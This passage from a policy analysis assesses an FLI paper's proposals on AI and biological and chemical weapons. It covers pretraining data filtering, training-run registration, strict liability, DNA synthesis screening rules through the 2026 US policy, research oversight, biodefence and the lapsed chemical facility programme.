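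Soice and colleagues' "preliminary assessment" was that removing under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, from training data would eliminate nearly all of the risk. PubMed then held about 36 million records, so 1% would be roughly 360,000. They do not explain how they reached the estimate. They accept that filtered models would be less useful in virology and neighbouring fields, but dismiss LLM contributions to those fields as a distant prospect. That judgement was outdated within about two years, when Swanson and colleagues used LLM agents to design antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus.

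Experiments since then suggest that filtering works better than sceptics might have expected:

- O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), after filtering out text relevant to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing power. The models kept their other abilities, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that the filter had removed.
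- In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic reported that filtering cut a model's accuracy on questions about CBRN weapons by a third, measured relative to random guessing, without much effect on useful abilities.
- Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026). They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. Their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level in medicine.

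The first result matters most for open-weight models because it offers a safeguard that stays in the model after release, which ordinary safety training does not. OpenAI used this approach when it filtered hazardous biological content from the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

The models in these experiments, though, were far smaller than the leading systems, and more capable models may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find.

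The other half of the recommendation is to keep hazardous information secret through "new classification levels". The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Most of the relevant virology is in journals in many countries, and classifying a paper that thousands of libraries hold would mainly draw attention to it. Classification might suit some future government research, but filtering doesn't require it, since a developer can leave a public paper out of the training data as easily as a secret one.

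A more practical idea is to grade new data by risk. Early in 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and other researchers proposed "biosecurity data levels" in the journal *Science*, modelled on the biosafety levels used for laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. Controls would tighten for the small share most likely to give a model dangerous capabilities, though approved researchers could still use it. Unlike Chaudhry and Klein's proposal, this would cover specialised design tools as well as LLMs. By June 2024 the Future of Life Institute was asking for restrictions on the data used to train specialised models too.

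For now, filtering is up to the developer. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor SB 53 requires it.

### Registering training runs and checking customers

Chaudhry and Klein want developers to register large purchases of computing power and large training runs. The government would then know about a powerful system before it existed and could ask for precautions. They also propose customer checks much like those at banks.

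Biden's order already required part of this at the time, in the form of reports on training runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make these reports quarterly and extend them to large computing clusters. Another proposal, from January 2024, would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained powerful models. The department had finalised neither proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which also ended the reporting duty.

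The remaining measures are mostly at state level, and they require the registration of companies rather than training runs. Large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California requires large developers to send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, according to CalMatters. These summaries could give some warning before a model's public launch, but not before its training.

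Any register based on computing power can miss the kinds of models this paper warns about. The MegaSyn experiment, its main evidence on chemical weapons, ran on a 2015 Mac. The largest version of Evo 2, from the family of genome models that King, Hie and colleagues used to design viruses, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per unit of data, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations. That exceeds the 10^23 threshold that Biden's order set for biological models but is only about a fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute warned more generally that a single measure could miss dangerous models and invite developers to game it.

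Customer checks can't cover downloaded models, which people can run without an account. They make more sense for closed models with unusual biological abilities. A company could give most users ordinary access and reserve riskier functions for verified scientists, who would get fewer refusals. No federal rule requires this. Executive Order 14409 provides for "trusted partners" with early access to some models, but its purpose is cybersecurity, and Liu points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing the partners.

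### Strict liability

Most of the measures above depend on a regulator knowing what to ask for. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which has to pay if its system causes harm. Under ordinary negligence rules, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability requires showing only that the system caused the harm. Chaudhry and Klein favour strict liability because AI systems are opaque and can develop unexpected abilities, which makes it hard for a court to decide what reasonable care would have been.

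The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out the legal argument in June 2024. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. FLI argued that training the most advanced AI systems qualifies, and compared it to running a nuclear power plant. Developers of smaller models, trained with about 10^23 to 10^25 operations, would face a less strict rule, under which courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise. A victim could also recover full damages from any company in the supply chain, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

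Holding a developer liable for a weapons attack is difficult partly because someone else commits the crime. Courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for what a criminal does with its product, and a developer could argue that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere. The uplift studies show how hard it would be to prove or disprove that argument. Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but would still have to prove that its product helped cause the attack.

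Liability can also give a developer too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what the firm is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so society should be willing to pay up to that much each year for safeguards that would remove the risk. But a firm worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. If the safeguards cost $20 million a year, the firm would save money by skipping them.

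| Value of the firm | Most it can lose | Expected loss per year | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $5 million | 5% |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $50 million | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 million | 100% |

Soice and colleagues mention that damages from a pandemic could exceed the value of any single company, and they treat this as a strong incentive to be careful. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so damages beyond that amount add no incentive. The same limit applies under a negligence rule, so it is no reason to prefer negligence. Liability should work better for a chemical attack that causes a few billion dollars of harm, which a large developer could pay for in full, than for a pandemic. Liability also puts the least pressure on small developers, including those that release model weights.

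Compulsory insurance is the usual reply. An insurer that had to cover more than the firm is worth would charge for the extra risk and might insist on safeguards. But no insurer could pay $1 trillion. In the nuclear industry, which FLI uses as a comparison, US law requires plant owners to buy private insurance and share further costs, but caps the industry's liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have turned out far worse, so that developers pay for some of the uninsurable risk in advance.

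Proposals in Congress differ on how much liability AI developers should face. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. The Senate draft that Stan describes would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That standard is closer to negligence than to what Chaudhry and Klein asked for, because a developer could defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

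## The measures aimed at DNA suppliers, laboratories and biodefence

The other three recommendations concern DNA suppliers, research oversight and biodefence. The supplier checks matter most to the paper's argument because they apply when a design becomes physical material, regardless of whether the customer had help from an LLM, a design tool or a textbook.

Chaudhry and Klein want to require Know Your Customer and Know Your Order checks from research laboratories, companies that provide "sequencing and synthesis services" and "other relevant stakeholders". Including sequencing companies is odd, because they read DNA that customers already have rather than making DNA that customers lack, as synthesis companies do. Later US policy has concentrated on synthesis.

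### How synthesis screening works

A typical order goes through five steps:

1. The customer sends the supplier the sequence it wants, as a string of letters.
2. Screening software compares the string with a database of sequences of concern.
3. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the material.
4. If the software flags the order, a specialist reviews it. Many flags are false alarms, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives. Others are real matches from people with good reasons, such as vaccine researchers.
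5. The supplier fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

Companies began doing this before any government asked them to. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed that others could misuse the technology, and by the middle of that decade private groups had written screening software for voluntary use. Federal guidance followed in 2010. Its current version, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, also asks customers who pass on a sequence of concern to verify the next recipient and keep a record. (ASPR is the federal health department's preparedness office.)

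Screening has to keep customers' orders secret, because they may contain unpublished work, and also the full list of dangerous sequences, because it would be useful to an attacker. SecureDNA, the one system that Chaudhry and Klein name, uses cryptography to protect both. Carsten Baum, Jens Berlips and colleagues describe it in *A System Capable of Verifiably and Privately Screening Global DNA Synthesis* (2024). Software at the supplier cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one. Several servers, each holding only part of a secret key, then turn the pieces into codes without being able to read them. The system compares these codes with a database of hazards encoded with the same key. The supplier learns whether there is a match but never sees the list, and the system's operators never see the order. The developers tested it on 67 million base pairs (DNA letters) from suppliers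 in the United States, Europe and China.

SecureDNA is free, which matters to small suppliers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT helped develop it and also co-wrote the paper on the MIT classroom exercise, which called for screening all synthetic DNA. FLI's main evidence on LLMs and the product it recommends therefore come partly from the same researcher, which Chaudhry and Klein do not mention. However, they offer SecureDNA only as an example, and a regulator would do better to set a performance standard that any system can try to meet.

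### Can screening catch AI-designed sequences?

Screening DNA orders against a database works best when the threat resembles a sequence already in it. AI tools can change a protein's sequence in ways that may preserve its function. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, gives this as a reason to improve screening as well as make it mandatory.

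Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues measured the problem in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025). They used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, then ran tens of thousands of the results through screening software that suppliers use. The software missed many of them. After its developers updated it, the new versions caught on average about 97% of the designs that the researchers considered most likely to work. The team did not make any of these proteins, so whether they would work was a prediction, as in the MegaSyn experiment.

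Svetlana Ikonomova and colleagues tested such predictions in the laboratory, using harmless stand-ins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025). They found that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein enough to escape detection while keeping it active. Design tools have kept improving, so screeners will need repeated updates and tests to keep up.

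Another approach is to mark AI designs at their source. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier that finds the watermark learns something about where the design came from, but it can infer very little from a missing watermark because most tools don't add one.

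### The demand for human customers

The least practical part of the recommendation is that suppliers should make sure no AI systems are involved in any correspondence about an order. Chaudhry and Klein were worried about the deceptive emails that LLMs can write.

But suppliers cannot reliably tell whether a person or an LLM wrote an email, and honest scientists now use LLMs to write theirs. AI agents are also part of ordinary research. The agents that Swanson and colleagues used to design antibody fragments did much of the work that leads up to an order, and a self-driving laboratory may need to buy materials for its next experiment without waiting for someone to fill in a form. A strict ban would make honest laboratories change how they work, while a dishonest customer would deny using AI.

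The paper's underlying concern is reasonable, and a supplier can address it without judging how an order is written. It can require a verified person at a verified institution to take legal responsibility for each order, whether a person or software wrote it. It can also confirm the order through contact details it has found independently. Banks already take a similar approach when a company's software makes payments, checking who owns the account and who authorised the software to use it.

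### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 screening policy

The White House issued the 2024 framework on 29 April. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it covered synthetic DNA and RNA as well as benchtop synthesis machines. Its requirements applied to recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers qualified by attesting to their own compliance.

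On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. During that time grant recipients had only a framework that the government had already decided to change.

The replacement screening policy came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* goes through its terms and calls the system workable.

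| | 2024 framework | 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| How a supplier qualifies | Attests to its own compliance | Becomes a certified "Adherent Supplier" |
| Shortest orders screened | 200 nucleotides (DNA or RNA letters), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who checks the software | No federal verification | NIST verifies screeners and red-teams them |
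| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | Machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern. A grant recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because the policy ties compliance to payment, false statements can also bring penalties under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

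This is close to what Chaudhry and Klein wanted from "standardized, scalably secure" screening. NIST verification is the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, since a supplier's own promise is weak evidence that its software works. Drew Endy of Stanford University also welcomed the change in comments to *Science* (summarised in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), but he warned that NIST has much to do in little time and may not get the money. The policy phases in over 340 days, taking full effect in October 2027, and makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

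Benchtop machines already in laboratories are another weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy applies only to new ones. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them to.

### Customers without federal money

The policy's largest gap is that it covers only people and organisations that take federal life-science funding. A private company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The government wants the policy to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI points out that it has provided no means of enforcing this. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may well screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

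Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further. The Senate's S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require suppliers to screen orders and customers and direct federal agencies to set up a national framework. H.R. 10197 is the House's counterpart. NTI sees strengths in each and wants the sponsors to merge them into a law with these features:

- It would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer has federal money and whether the buyer is American or foreign.
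- The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.
- NIST would test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026. NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress, when the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The bills have unusually broad support. An open letter published on 3 June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise the letter. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. They warned of "a real possibility"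 that the knowledge barriers which have kept biological weapons from bad actors "will meaningfully erode".

That warning is more cautious than FLI's paper, which treated the erosion as already under way. The AI companies also give up very little by making it, because the duties they endorsed fall on a different industry. Their support would be stronger evidence of concern if they had used the letter to ask for binding limits on their own models. The DNA manufacturers, by contrast, would be asking Congress to regulate their own industry.

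Companies that already screen may support a universal rule partly out of self-interest, because it would end their disadvantage against competitors that skip the expense. The rule could also give them an unfair advantage. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, among the main policy risks. Large firms might, for example, support paperwork requirements that a small competitor cannot afford. Free software lowers the cost of comparing sequences, but someone still has to review flagged orders and check customers. Public tests that any screener can take, which NIST is now supposed to run, are probably the best protection against capture.

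Foreign suppliers are harder to deal with. In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found that many of them, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins is more optimistic because the American market is valuable, and if foreign companies must screen to sell there, many may decide to screen everyone. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are also working on their own measures. An American requirement would have less effect on suppliers that sell only in their home countries.

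For comparison, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, while legitimate customers still get DNA cheaply and easily. Even a campaign devoted to screening does not expect complete coverage by then. Screening can make an attack harder and more likely to attract attention, but a government that relied on it alone would be taking a large risk.

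### Oversight of dual-use research

Oversight of dual-use research starts when a scientist proposes an experiment, before the purchase of materials that screening covers. Chaudhry and Klein wanted the federal guidance to cover AI and the responsible agencies to set up working groups with experts in both AI and biosecurity. The other half of their recommendation concerned AI risk frameworks, which changed sooner than the guidance. In July 2024, NIST's voluntary profile for generative AI listed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among twelve main risks.

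In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause pandemics. It did not regulate purely computational work but encouraged institutions to oversee it. Some did, including the Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research centre in Michigan, whose *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025) includes a procedure for identifying such projects. The federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May Executive Order 14292 required its replacement.

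The White House science office approved a new policy on 20 July 2026 that is stricter about laboratory work. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* explains that it prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for certain research abroad. Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each attest that a project does not fall into a prohibited category. The policy was due to start in mid-November.

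The policy lets researchers build AI models, and even use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in the life sciences, roughly the working group that Chaudhry and Klein asked for.

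Oversight can reasonably be limited to physical work, because a design cannot infect anyone, most computational biology is harmless, and reviewing every modelling project would overwhelm the reviewers. However, a design is easier to copy than a sample in a freezer, and the people who later build it might not be under federal oversight. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on synthesis screening, which also has a gap in its coverage of privately funded work. The government says it will explore whether to extend the research rules to such work.

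Scientists have objected mainly to the treatment of laboratory research. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the broad categories will impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Universities may avoid useful work for fear of breaking the rules if even supporters cannot tell what the policy forbids.

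### Biodefence

Chaudhry and Klein's sixth recommendation is a list of measures ranging from early warning and medical countermeasures to penalties for accidents and misuse. They give no budget or order of priority, so the list is hard to disagree with but offers a government little guidance on what to do first.

The biodefence recommendation also depends least on the paper's claims about AI, because a stockpile of masks is as useful against a natural pandemic as against an engineered one. Gronvall made a similar point to *Science* about the 2026 screening policy, calling DNA screening only one of many tools and asking for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

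AI affects what kind of early warning is worth funding. Most diagnostic tests look for a known sequence and may miss a new pathogen. An alternative is to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. This costs more but does not require a list of expected threats. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), also devotes a chapter to detection and treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring systems failed.

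The US has cut and then partly rebuilt its biodefence capacity since FLI's paper. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Developers can adapt these vaccines to a new virus unusually quickly, which makes them valuable against an unfamiliar pathogen. The department argued that they do not protect well enough against respiratory infections and said it would fund other kinds of vaccine. A year later the administration was rebuilding some of what it had cut. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* attributes this to growing fears that AI could enable biological attacks.

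### The missing controls on chemicals

None of the supplier checks above addresses chemical weapons, because making a nerve agent does not require synthetic DNA. Chaudhry and Klein justify customer and order checks only as a way to keep "potentially dangerous sequences" from malevolent actors. Their phrase "other relevant stakeholders" could include chemical suppliers, but they propose no duty on anyone who sells precursors. This is a serious omission, given how much of the paper is about chemical weapons.

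The DNA screening system would not be easy to copy for chemicals. A DNA sequence contains a lot of information about what the material does, so a screener can often identify the hazard from the order itself. An order for an industrial chemical contains much less information, and many precursors have ordinary uses that require large quantities. For a newly designed poison that isn't on any watch-list, checking the customer would matter more than checking the order.

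The United States did have a programme to secure dangerous chemicals at home, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. It allowed the Department of Homeland Security to inspect high-risk sites, require them to protect their stocks against theft and attack, and check their staff against the government's terrorist watch-list. Congress let that authority lapse on 28 July 2023 and had still not restored it two years later. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. FLI's paper, published seven months after the lapse, does not mention it, although renewing the programme would have been a simpler request than most of the eight the paper makes.
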